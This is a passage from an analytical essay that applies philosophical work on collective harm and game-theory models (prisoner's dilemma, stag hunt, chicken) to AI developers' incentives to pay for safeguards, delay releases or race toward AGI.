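Nefsky rejects Kagan's proof. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) summarises her position: any thresholds may be so vague that one switch never takes the victim across them. Kagan's proof resembles the Sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap of sand never stops it being a heap, although taking enough grains does. Nefsky regards the paradox as unsolved, so it cannot be used to prove that harmless steps are impossible. She also doubts that the victim's answers are a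 reliable guide to the pain, because damage to the body might change what the victim reports without changing what the victim feels.

Hedden reaches Kagan's conclusion without relying on what the victim reports. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, all the settings would be equally painful, and the highest would be only as painful as no current at all. But the highest setting is more painful than that, so at least one step must change the amount of pain, even if the victim cannot tell which. The victim's inability to tell neighbouring settings apart shows only that the steps are small.

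Hedden argues that some collective problems still have no threshold because some outcomes are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal either. A philosophy job and a journalism job may be on a par. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 for the philosopher would make the philosophy job better, but it does not. A small increase in carbon emissions could also leave the world on a par with how it would otherwise have been, because it makes some people more comfortable and others less. In Hedden's version of the torture machine, every switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from burning to throbbing or back. Neighbouring settings are on a par, so no single switch makes things worse, yet the last setting is far worse than the first.

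To repair the argument, Hedden considers someone who has no idea how many others will flip their switches. Suppose there are n people, and write O_k for the outcome in which k of them flip. The number of others who flip could be anything from 0 to n − 1, each with probability 1/n. If you leave your switch alone, the possible outcomes are O_0 to O_(n−1). If you flip it, they are O_1 to O_n. Every outcome from O_1 to O_(n−1) is equally likely either way, so these cancel, and

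EU(not flipping) − EU(flipping) = [U(O_0) − U(O_n)] / n

Because of parity, no single set of numbers U represents how good the outcomes are. Hedden therefore uses a rule called Prospectism, under which an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one set of numbers consistent with the rankings that do hold. O_0 is better than O_n on every such set, so flipping is never permissible.

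The right-hand side of the formula is an equal share of the total harm. This is the correct expected harm for someone who considers every number of other contributors equally likely, although it is a mistake to treat it as the harm each person actually causes. The calculation also works for the original torture machine, whether or not any switch has a perceptible effect. It fails if the person knows exactly how many others will flip their switches, and Prospectism then permits flipping in the parity version. With partial knowledge, the answer depends on the details.

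Hedden offers no such fix for infinite cases. Suppose infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to heaven if finitely many flip theirs and to hell if infinitely many do. One person's switch can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of being pivotal. Hedden grants that expected-value reasoning cannot show that flipping is wrong here, but thinks consequentialists can accept this because people have no firm judgement about such a strange case.

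### Whether the excuse covers the whole group

Chappell replies more generally to arguments that individuals are powerless. These arguments are meant to count against consequentialism by showing that people who each follow it correctly can together produce a disaster. He argues that when one person's contribution really is useless, the contributions of everyone willing to help are often useless too.

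Because of the buffer, even in Richard's best month, when he sells 16,000 shirts, it would take more than 2,000 extra purchases to make him print more. If only 500 people would ever buy a shirt for moral reasons, they cannot change his plans even by acting together, and there is nothing wrong with advising each of them not to bother. If 10,000 people might do so, none of them can be nearly as confident that sales will stay below the threshold. Neither case is clearly one in which the group can change the outcome but no individual can.

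Chappell gives a similar answer to a case of Nefsky's in which each torturer receives a pleasant massage for adding a barely perceptible amount of pain. If the massages are worth more in total than the victim's suffering, a consequentialist should approve of the arrangement, however unattractive that conclusion is. If they are worth less, the massages cannot each outweigh the pain added to earn them.

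This reply works best when the willing contributors are too few to succeed. When there are enough of them, each may still have good evidence that the others will do nothing. Ten thousand people could all want Richard to print more shirts and all correctly predict that nobody else will buy one. A lone purchase would then be useless, even though the group could succeed by buying together. These people lack assurance that the others will buy, and an argument about averages does not provide it.

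### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Parfit also proposed judging acts by what people do together. On his principle, an act that makes nobody worse off can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The torturers, for example, each act wrongly because together they cause agony. Likewise, an act that benefits nobody by itself may be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set that brings a benefit.

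Nefsky asks which acts belong to the set that together caused the harm. A torturer who says that flipping his switch made no difference can add that it was therefore not one of those acts. Parfit tried to specify which acts belong by adding further principles, but later admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

Other philosophers have tried to explain membership or replace it. Christopher Kutz holds that people share responsibility for a joint project if they act intending to do their part in it. Garrett Cullity appeals to fairness, arguing that when some members of a group are meeting its obligation, it is unfair for the rest to leave the work to them. Nefsky objects to both accounts because a useless act does not seem to be anyone's part or fair share. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, with one member who is only as strong as a two-year-old. His pushing neither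 moves the car faster nor spares the others any effort, so it is hard to see why fairness would require it.

The value of expressing solidarity does not explain why a person should make a useless contribution, since someone with a pint of water could support the thirsty men in the desert just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also considers a proposal by Wieland and van Oeveren that does not depend on intentions. On their account, people participate if they add to whatever quantity produces the outcome, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky tests this with starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Adding a dollar to a ten-dollar bill increases the money in the machine, but the hikers still get only two bars.

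Nefsky's solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. A pint of water can help relieve the men's thirst, even if they would have felt the same without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, finds the same idea in how people think about elections. A Hillary Clinton supporter may see her own vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without thinking it will decide the result. The example shows that people think this way but does not establish that they are right.

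Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that Nefsky's account fails to meet three conditions she herself sets for a solution. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that the account gives problematic results in some cases, and that if people do sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it is not the reason Nefsky identifies.

### How much to spend

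A developer has to decide whether to contribute and how much, and expected utility sets an upper limit on the amount. In the five-developer example, one developer's safeguards are worth buying for society at any price up to about $92 billion. Dividing the total benefit equally gives nearly the same limit in this case. If all five developers paid, the expected loss would fall by about $471 billion, and a fifth of that is about $94 billion.

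Parfit's principle about sets of acts doesn't specify how large a contribution must be. Whether someone pours a teaspoon or a pint of water into the cart, they belong to the group that relieves the men's thirst. Likewise, a developer could claim to belong to the group that reduces the risk whether it spends $1 million or $1 billion on safety.

Fairness gives a more definite amount. If five similar companies need to spend $5 billion between them, each company's fair share is $1 billion. But if the companies differ in size, they need a rule for dividing the bill, and on Cullity's account nobody owes anything until others have started to pay. A developer deciding whether to go first therefore couldn't use it to work out how much to spend.

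Nefsky's idea of helping could determine how much to contribute if progress came in degrees, but this would require a way to measure progress. If the measure is how much an act raises the chance of a good outcome, the answer is the same as under expected utility. Nye (2024) observes that philosophers writing on collective action have focused almost exclusively on why people have reason to contribute. A company choosing between a budget of $10 million and one of $1 billion therefore has little guidance beyond expected utility.

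### Five contributors instead of millions

The worry about imperceptible effects largely disappears when there are only five contributors, because a developer's safeguards remove a 0.92% chance of the entire catastrophe rather than spreading a faint benefit over millions of people.

Buffers also don't matter in the basic example, because no particular number of careless developers triggers the harm. Kagan mentions cases of this kind, in which each person has a fixed chance of setting off a disaster whatever the others do. The size of the group is then irrelevant, and nobody needs to guess how close the group is to a threshold.

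Other safety measures may have thresholds even among five companies. Suppose a scheme for sharing reports of near misses works only if at least three of the five join, and would lower the shared risk by one percentage point, a reduction worth $100 billion. A developer's decision to join determines whether the scheme works if exactly two of its four rivals join.

| What the developer believes about its four rivals | Chance that joining is pivotal | Expected value to society |
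|---|---|---|
| Any number from none to four is equally likely to join | 20% | $20 billion |
| Each has an independent 50% chance of joining | 37.5% | $37.5 billion |
| Each has an independent 10% chance of joining | 4.9% | $4.9 billion |
| Exactly two will join | 100% | $100 billion |
| None will join, or all four will | 0% | Nothing |

Even the pessimistic developer in the third row has a far better chance of being pivotal than a voter in a national election. But the threshold argument assumes that contributors don't know how close the total is to the threshold, and this is less likely to hold among five companies that can find out about one another. A shopper almost never learns that a purchase will be the twenty-fifth, whereas a developer could easily learn that two rivals have joined and the scheme needs one more, or that nobody else is interested.

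Overdetermination remains a serious objection in small groups. Aylsworth and Pham describe two people, Jack and Jill, either of whom can kill an animal for a meal. The harm is the same whether one or both kill it, so Jill prevents it only if Jack refrains too. By Aylsworth and Pham's calculation, she should refrain if the probability that Jack refrains, multiplied by the harm, exceeds what she gains from the meat.

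Developers whose systems share a flaw are in a similar position. Suppose the flaw creates a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the risk falls to 1% only if all five developers spend $1 billion each on a remedy. One developer's payment does nothing unless the other four also pay. But the reduction is worth $100 billion to society, so the payment is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that all the others will pay. If the other four decide independently, it is enough for each to have about a 32% chance of paying.

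Pre-emption, Venkatesh's term for cases in which someone else would do the same thing if you did not, can occur in a group of any size. His example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is George, a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George's work could have enormous effects, but if he refuses, an equally capable scientist will do the same research. Market competition can have the same result. A clothing manufacturer that improves its workers' conditions may lose its orders to a harsher rival, leaving just as many people working in bad conditions.

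The objection that rivals will cause the harm anyway has little force against a developer's safeguards against accidents in its own systems, since a rival won't necessarily cause the accident that the developer prevents. It is stronger for misuse and strongest for delay, because rivals can supply what the developer withholds. Even then, rivals rarely replace all of it. Venkatesh says that cutting carbon emissions by one tonne probably lowers the world's total by some amount less than a tonne. A developer that delays a release therefore has to estimate how much of the avoided risk its rivals will create instead.

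## When safety work is a prisoner's dilemma

A safeguard can benefit society more than it costs and still lose money for the developer that pays for it. In the five-developer example, one developer's $1 billion payment reduces the expected social loss by about $92 billion, but that developer's private stake is only $50 billion. If it pays alone, the shared risk falls by 0.92 percentage points, which reduces its own expected loss by $0.46 billion (0.92% of $50 billion). If the other four also pay, its payment lowers the risk by 0.96 points, which is worth $0.48 billion to it. Not paying is its dominant strategy because it recovers less than half of its payment in either case.

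Yet if all five pay, the shared risk falls by 4.71 points and each developer gains $2.35 billion. After the cost of the safeguards, each is $1.35 billion better off than if nobody had paid. The table gives one developer's total expected cost, which is its expected loss from a catastrophe plus the price of any safeguards it buys.

| How many of the other four pay | Expected cost if this developer pays | Expected cost if it does not |
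|---|---|---|
| None | $5.34 billion | $4.80 billion |
| One | $4.88 billion | $4.34 billion |
| Two | $4.41 billion | $3.88 billion |
| Three | $3.93 billion | $3.41 billion |
| All four | $3.45 billion | $2.93 billion |

In every row, a developer's cost is a little over half a billion dollars lower if it doesn't pay. But each developer's cost is lower when all five pay ($3.45 billion) than when none do ($4.80 billion). A developer does best by not paying while the others pay and worst by paying alone, so the payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma.

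A partial agreement could still help. If three developers paid and two refused, each payer would be $0.40 billion better off than if nobody paid, and each free rider would gain $1.40 billion. Two developers would not cover their costs, so an agreement needs at least three members to be worth joining. Each member would still prefer to be outside it.

Even an agreement among all five developers would serve only their own interests. Each would pay up to $2.35 billion for safeguards if the others did the same, but the public would gain from safeguards costing up to about $94 billion per developer.

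### Cost as a share of the stake

The kind of game depends on the cost of the safeguards as a fraction of the private stake. In the example, that fraction is 2% ($1 billion out of $50 billion). With the same risks and the same five developers, the fraction can fall into one of four ranges.

| Cost as a share of the private stake | Private stake if safeguards cost $1 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|
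| Below 0.92% | Above $108 billion | Paying is dominant |
| 0.92% to 0.96% | $104 billion to $108 billion | Stag hunt |
| 0.96% to 4.71% | $21 billion to $104 billion | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 4.71% | Below $21 billion | Developers do not gain even if all pay |

A developer gains by paying for safeguards if their marginal effect on the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by its private stake, exceeds their cost. This effect is smallest, at 0.92 percentage points, when no rival has safeguards, because a rival is then most likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. A developer whose cost is below 0.92% of its stake therefore gains by paying, whatever its rivals do.

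The marginal effect is largest, at 0.96 points, when all four rivals have safeguards. If the cost is between 0.92% and 0.96% of the stake, a developer gains by paying when all the others pay but loses by paying alone. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the others do. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both Nash equilibria. The range is narrow because rivals' safeguards barely change the value of one's own when the risks are small. If three developers each had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe and could halve it, the game would be a stag hunt at costs between 1.6% and 14.4% of the stake.

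When safety work costs between 0.96% and 4.71% of the stake, a developer's own investment never benefits it enough to cover the cost, but the investments of all five developers together do. The upper limit is nearly five times the lower one because there are five developers. With only two, the prisoner's dilemma would arise at costs from 0.99% to 1.97%. This agrees with Olson's view that small groups have less trouble serving their common interest.

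If the safeguards cost more than 4.71% of the stake, the developers would turn down even a binding agreement. Suppose they cost each developer $5 billion, or 10% of the stake. If all the developers paid, each would lose about $2.65 billion, although the public would still gain many times the cost. Better coordination between the companies would not help, because they have no common interest in paying. A government would have to require the safeguards or subsidise them.

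### What sets the stake

For a company that cares only about money, the private stake is at most the value its owners would lose. Debt can make this smaller than the value of the business. If a business is worth $50 billion and owes $30 billion, its shareholders have $20 billion to lose. Spending $1 billion on safeguards would cost them 5% of their stake, and they would not gain even if every rival paid too. But shareholders who owned all five companies would have a combined stake of $250 billion, and each $1 billion payment would save them about $2.3 billion.

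Liability law is supposed to make a company take into account the harm it does to others. If a court could collect the whole $10 trillion from the developer responsible, reducing that developer's risk by one percentage point would save it about $100 billion in expected damages, so it would willingly pay for safeguards. But under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. A company worth $50 billion becomes insolvent long before it has paid $10 trillion, so $10 trillion in damages would deter it little more than $50 billion. Legal economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability also adds no incentive if the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway or leave no working courts.

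It also matters whether a developer suffers from catastrophes that its rivals cause. The example assumes that it loses the full $50 billion whoever causes the catastrophe. If it lost this only when its own system was responsible, its safeguards would be worth $0.5 billion to it, and its rivals' safeguards would be worth nothing to it. Each developer would then lose by paying for safeguards even if all of them paid, so this would not be a prisoner's dilemma. A catastrophe would still harm the public, but no developer would have a financial reason to prevent that harm.

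People who run AI companies would be among the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US government agencies value an average American's life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, a developer that counted the lives of 5,000 employees would add $50 billion to its stake, bringing the total to $100 billion. It would still be just inside the prisoner's dilemma.

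An executive's fear for her own life could have a larger effect, because she spends mostly other people's money. Suppose she owns 1% of the company and a catastrophe would certainly kill her. Her share of the cost is $10 million, and the safeguards are worth $4.6 million to her as a shareholder. They also reduce her risk of death by 0.92 percentage points, which makes up the difference if she values her life at about $580 million or more. An executive with no shares bears none of the cost, so she would favour the safeguards whatever value she put on her life, unless paying for them put her job or bonus at risk.

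Slight concern for strangers is enough to change the result. If the developer counts each dollar lost by others as 0.6 cents lost by itself, its stake rises by $60 billion to $110 billion, and paying becomes its dominant strategy.

An impartial developer gives everyone's losses full weight, so its stake is the full $10 trillion. It uses the same probabilities as its selfish rivals and knows equally well that they may not pay. Paying is dominant as long as safeguards cost less than 0.92% of the developer's stake, and $1 billion is only 0.01% of $10 trillion. The impartial developer therefore pays even if it is certain that nobody else will.

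### Current valuations and the cost of delay

The leading developers are now worth far more than $50 billion. Anthropic's November 2026 share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

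If a catastrophe would wipe out these valuations, the $1 billion safeguards would cost each company less than 0.1% of what it stands to lose. Lowering the shared risk by 0.92 percentage points would be worth between $10 billion and $14 billion to either company. With the example's probabilities, companies of this size should therefore buy the safeguards out of self-interest, even if their rivals do not. A smaller competitor with a $50 billion stake would do better to free ride on their spending.

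This conclusion depends heavily on the invented risks. Suppose each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.02% instead of 2%, and safeguards again halve it. For a company valued at $1.25 trillion, one payment is worth only about $0.12 billion. Payments by all five are worth about $0.62 billion to the company, so it would not spend $1 billion even as part of an agreement. Executives who think a catastrophe very unlikely can therefore refuse to pay without being in a prisoner's dilemma.

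Delay costs much more than the safeguards in the example. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A full quarter without sales would therefore have cost Anthropic revenue equal to 1.1% to 1.5% of its value, and OpenAI 0.8%. If such a pause halved the developer's risk from 2% to 1%, Anthropic's loss would fall within the prisoner's dilemma range and OpenAI's just below it.

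Lost revenue is only a rough guide to the cost. A company that paused would save some of its computing expenses, and one that merely postponed a new model could keep selling the old ones. But customers who left might not come back, and the market is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026 alone. A delay that permanently reduced the value of a $1.25 trillion company by 2% would cost it $25 billion. The ratio of cost to stake would be the same as in the original example, so the company would face the same dilemma.

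A developer's loss from delaying also depends on whether its rivals delay. Much of the loss consists of customers moving to rivals, and fewer can move if every developer waits. A joint delay could therefore benefit all the developers even if each would lose more than 4.71% of its stake by delaying alone. But each would still be strongly tempted to break an agreement to delay, because it could then take customers from all the others.

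### What a whole society would pay

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI if its people care only about themselves. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. At the same value per life, the $10 trillion social loss in the five-developer example is equivalent to a million deaths, which is small compared with the losses Jones considers.

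In his model, one decision-maker represents the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. There is a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. If N people each spend x on prevention, the chance is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀. At the best level of spending, another dollar of prevention is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

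Jones's central case has a 1% risk, half of which is removable. Spending a full year's GDP on prevention would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best spending level is 8.3% of GDP.

Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period, from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs.

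In another 33.1% of the runs, the best level of spending was zero. This happens when even the first dollar of prevention is worth less than a dollar of consumption, because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it. For instance, if spending could remove only a tenth of the 1% risk instead of half, with the other central values unchanged, the country should spend nothing. This share of runs depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not an estimate of the chance that prevention is not worth its cost.

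When Jones gave weight to a future population equal in size to the present one, the average rose to 18.4% of GDP and the share of runs at zero fell to 15%. Allowing the initial risk to be as high as 10% instead, without any concern for future people, raised the average to 20.7%.

Nobody in Jones's model can free ride, because a single decision-maker sets everyone's contribution. The results therefore describe what a country should spend through taxes or regulation, not what one company should spend on its own. Jones separately observes that AI developers' decisions have huge effects on other people, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly worse than it could be for everyone. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

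Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma. As he describes it, each developer thinks that slowing down would not change what happens, and that it should stay in the race because it may be safer than the others. His spending model cannot confirm this because it doesn't include developers or their payoffs. The belief that slowing down would change nothing is also stronger than a prisoner's dilemma requires. In the five-developer example, a developer's safeguards do lower the danger, and it holds back on them only because most of the benefit goes to others. A developer that believed its restraint changed nothing would have no reason to spend on safety even if it counted everyone's losses.

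### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND Corporation researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out the payoffs for two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

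Suppose both start at the baseline pace, where each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c instead. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that it gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side of the inequality is the value of a better chance of winning, and the right side is the loss from the danger. When the inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is a coordination game that also has an equilibrium in which both countries keep to the baseline pace, and both are better off in that equilibrium.

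With invented payoffs of 100 for winning and 20 for losing, and a 20% chance that a country that slows down alone still wins, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table compares a shared cost below 24 with one above it.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the slower | 54 for the faster country, 6 for the slower |
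| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

At a cost of 10, accelerating is the dominant strategy. At a cost of 30, a country does best to match its rival, whether the rival keeps to the baseline pace or accelerates.

In this model, a country always does better to match a rival that accelerates, however large the shared cost. This is because the model assumes that one accelerating country creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing, so holding back alone does not reduce it. In the five-developer example, by contrast, every developer adds to the risk. If the cost in RAND's model were 30 for each country that accelerated, and so 60 if both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 6 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. The baseline pace would then be dominant. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than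 one.

In a second version, the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. They can agree to keep to the baseline pace, with each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. With the invented payoffs, a shared cost of 10 and the same interim income at either pace, the threat deters cheating if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42%. If AGI is likely to arrive sooner, a country that cheats may win before its rival can respond. The threat also works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

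These results may not apply to companies. The model has only two players, both with the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the danger, and it assumes that governments direct their companies' choices. It also treats the cost as fixed, leaving out races that may kill the winner. Choosing the slower speed in the model is much more like delaying than like buying safeguards, so the model does not show that a company that keeps competing should refuse to pay for safeguards.

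### Safety that customers pay for

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety when accidents cost them money directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking can damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

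An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Its own profit therefore rises by more than the profit of the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's model, the ratio of the two gains is

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of competing firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. Each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of what it gains comes from its rivals. This is almost the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma between AI developers, in which the firms would all profit from spending more. Competition also reduces profits, however, and in Tsoy's model each firm's safety spending falls as more firms enter the market.

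The provider has a different problem. Its safety training improves the model for every customer, but it recovers only part of that benefit through its negotiated fees, so it may invest too little. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety training, but they don't because each negotiates separately. AI developers that sell access to their models are in the provider's position.

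Liability does not necessarily solve this. If a regulator only moves some existing liability from customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and investment stays the same. New liability makes safety work more valuable but also lowers profits. Investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the accidents that the new liability covers, and may fall if it cannot.

Tsoy restricts the model to errors with limited consequences, which excludes catastrophic risks. When a travel agency's chatbot misbehaves, only that agency loses customers. A catastrophe would harm all the developers and their customers, so a customer gains little extra protection by choosing the most careful developer. But the same safeguards may prevent both kinds of harm. If the $1 billion safeguards in the five-developer example also earned or saved a developer with a $50 billion stake more than $0.54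 billion through extra sales or avoided fines, their net cost would fall below $0.46 billion, and that developer would buy them whatever its rivals did.

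## When it is a different game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating even when everyone else cooperates. In a race to build very powerful AI, that gain is the prize for finishing first, which a catastrophe would destroy. If the danger is great enough, a developer would not want to race even if its rivals had stopped, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### Building or pausing

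An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out how great the danger has to be. Two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, each gets 0. Otherwise, the side that finishes first gets W if it keeps control of its system, and the other gets −W, because the winner uses its system to take what the loser has. With probability p, the winner loses control and both get D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

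In the usual letters for the four payoffs, this gives:

- both pause: R = 0
- build alone: T = (1 − p)W + pD
- pause while the other builds: S = −(1 − p)W + pD
- both build: P = pD

The prizes drop out of the last line because an even chance of W or −W averages to zero.

Two of the comparisons never change. A joint pause is better than a joint race, and a side whose rival builds does better to build too. The type of game therefore depends on whether building alone is better than a joint pause. It is better if (1 − p)W > p|D|, which rearranges to

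p < W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that boundary and a stag hunt above it, where each side prefers to pause if the other will. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1%. The table uses invented payoffs with the nine-to-one ratio, W = 10 and D = −90.

| One side's situation | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
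|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| It pauses and the other builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

The post is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that AI cannot be controlled the way nuclear weapons have been. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view Ash was attacking, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A side that has paused therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In the model, the 50% threshold is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

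The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues has a similar boundary. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concludes that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

### How much trust a pause needs

Even above the boundary, both sides building remains an equilibrium. According to the LessWrong post, a treaty there would not strictly need enforcement, since neither side would want to break it while the other complied. But each side would still need to be sure that the other will comply.

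The payoffs show how sure a side has to be. If r is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

r > (1 − p)W / (p|D|)

With the nine-to-one ratio and a 20% chance of catastrophe, a side should pause if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will pause too. At a 12% chance of catastrophe, it needs 81% confidence, and at exactly 10% it needs certainty. Just above 10%, then, both sides pausing is an equilibrium, but a small doubt about the rival is enough reason for a side not to pause.

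The post is correct that the boundary does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the amount of trust required does. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of catastrophe rises from 44% to 62%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be unstable because a side that fell a few months behind might never catch up. This risk makes the good equilibrium harder to reach, but it does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

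In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend cooperation between the United States and China in similar terms. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Those who want to race assume that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is dangerous for three reasons. A rival might attack the project before it was finished. The technology would have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every other military, and people are most likely to lose control of it when it improves fast. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

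Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each country if both show restraint and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a country that is more than 11% confident its rival will also show restraint. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

The low figure comes from illustrative payoffs in which mutual restraint is worth five times as much as winning alone. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would still build superintelligence, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers subjection to China as bad as extinction. Their hopes for inspection also depend on superintelligence requiring huge, visible data centres, and they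 acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing.

### When every system adds to the danger

In the LessWrong model, only the first superintelligence matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one. This assumption fits a future takeover better than present risks, because competing AI companies now sell similar systems and none can stop the others.

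Suppose instead that each system has its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 20%, the total risk from two systems is 36%. With W = 10 and D = −90, a side gets −32.4 if both build and −26 if it pauses while the other builds. It also does better to pause if its rival pauses, so pausing is dominant. Game theorists call this a harmony game, because each player's self-interest leads to the outcome both prefer. The post's author acknowledges this possibility in the comments. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk per system is below 10%, a stag hunt between 10% and 11.1%, and a harmony game above 11.1%.

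If losing the race is not so bad, the game can also be chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose the loser of the AI race gets 0 instead of −10, perhaps because it expects the winner to treat it well, and each system has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. A side gets 2 if it builds alone, 0 if both pause, −7.2 if only its rival builds, and −9.6 if both build. Each side would rather build if its rival pauses, but pause if its rival builds.

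In a game of chicken, a developer gains by convincing its rivals that it will never stop, because they are then better off giving way. This is dangerous because two developers may each commit to never stopping before learning that the other has.

### From pausing to paying for safeguards

A developer that pauses gives up its chance of winning, whereas one that invests in safeguards stays in the race and may only slow down a little. Investing in safeguards unilaterally can therefore be worthwhile even when pausing unilaterally would be a mistake.

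In the first LessWrong model, building is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Suppose a developer's safeguards would halve the risk from its own system to 2.5% but make it less likely to win against a rival without safeguards. If its chance of winning stayed at 50%, its expected payoff would rise from −4.5 to −3.25. Each percentage point drop in that chance lowers its expected payoff by 0.215, so the developer still gains if the drop is less than 5.8 points.

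If the rival already has safeguards, the developer gains by skipping its own only if this raises its chance of winning by more than 7.4 points. So safety spending produces three different games, depending on how much speed it costs:

| Winning chance lost by being the only one with safeguards | Game |
|---|---|
| Less than 5.8 points | Paying is dominant |
| 5.8 to 7.4 points | Stag hunt |
| More than 7.4 points | Prisoner's dilemma |

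The table leaves out the cost of safeguards, and including it would lower both limits. It also assumes the developer bears the whole loss if a catastrophe happens. A developer who expects to be rich and safe elsewhere when the system fails has a smaller |D|, and therefore less reason to pay for safeguards.

### Speed bought with safety

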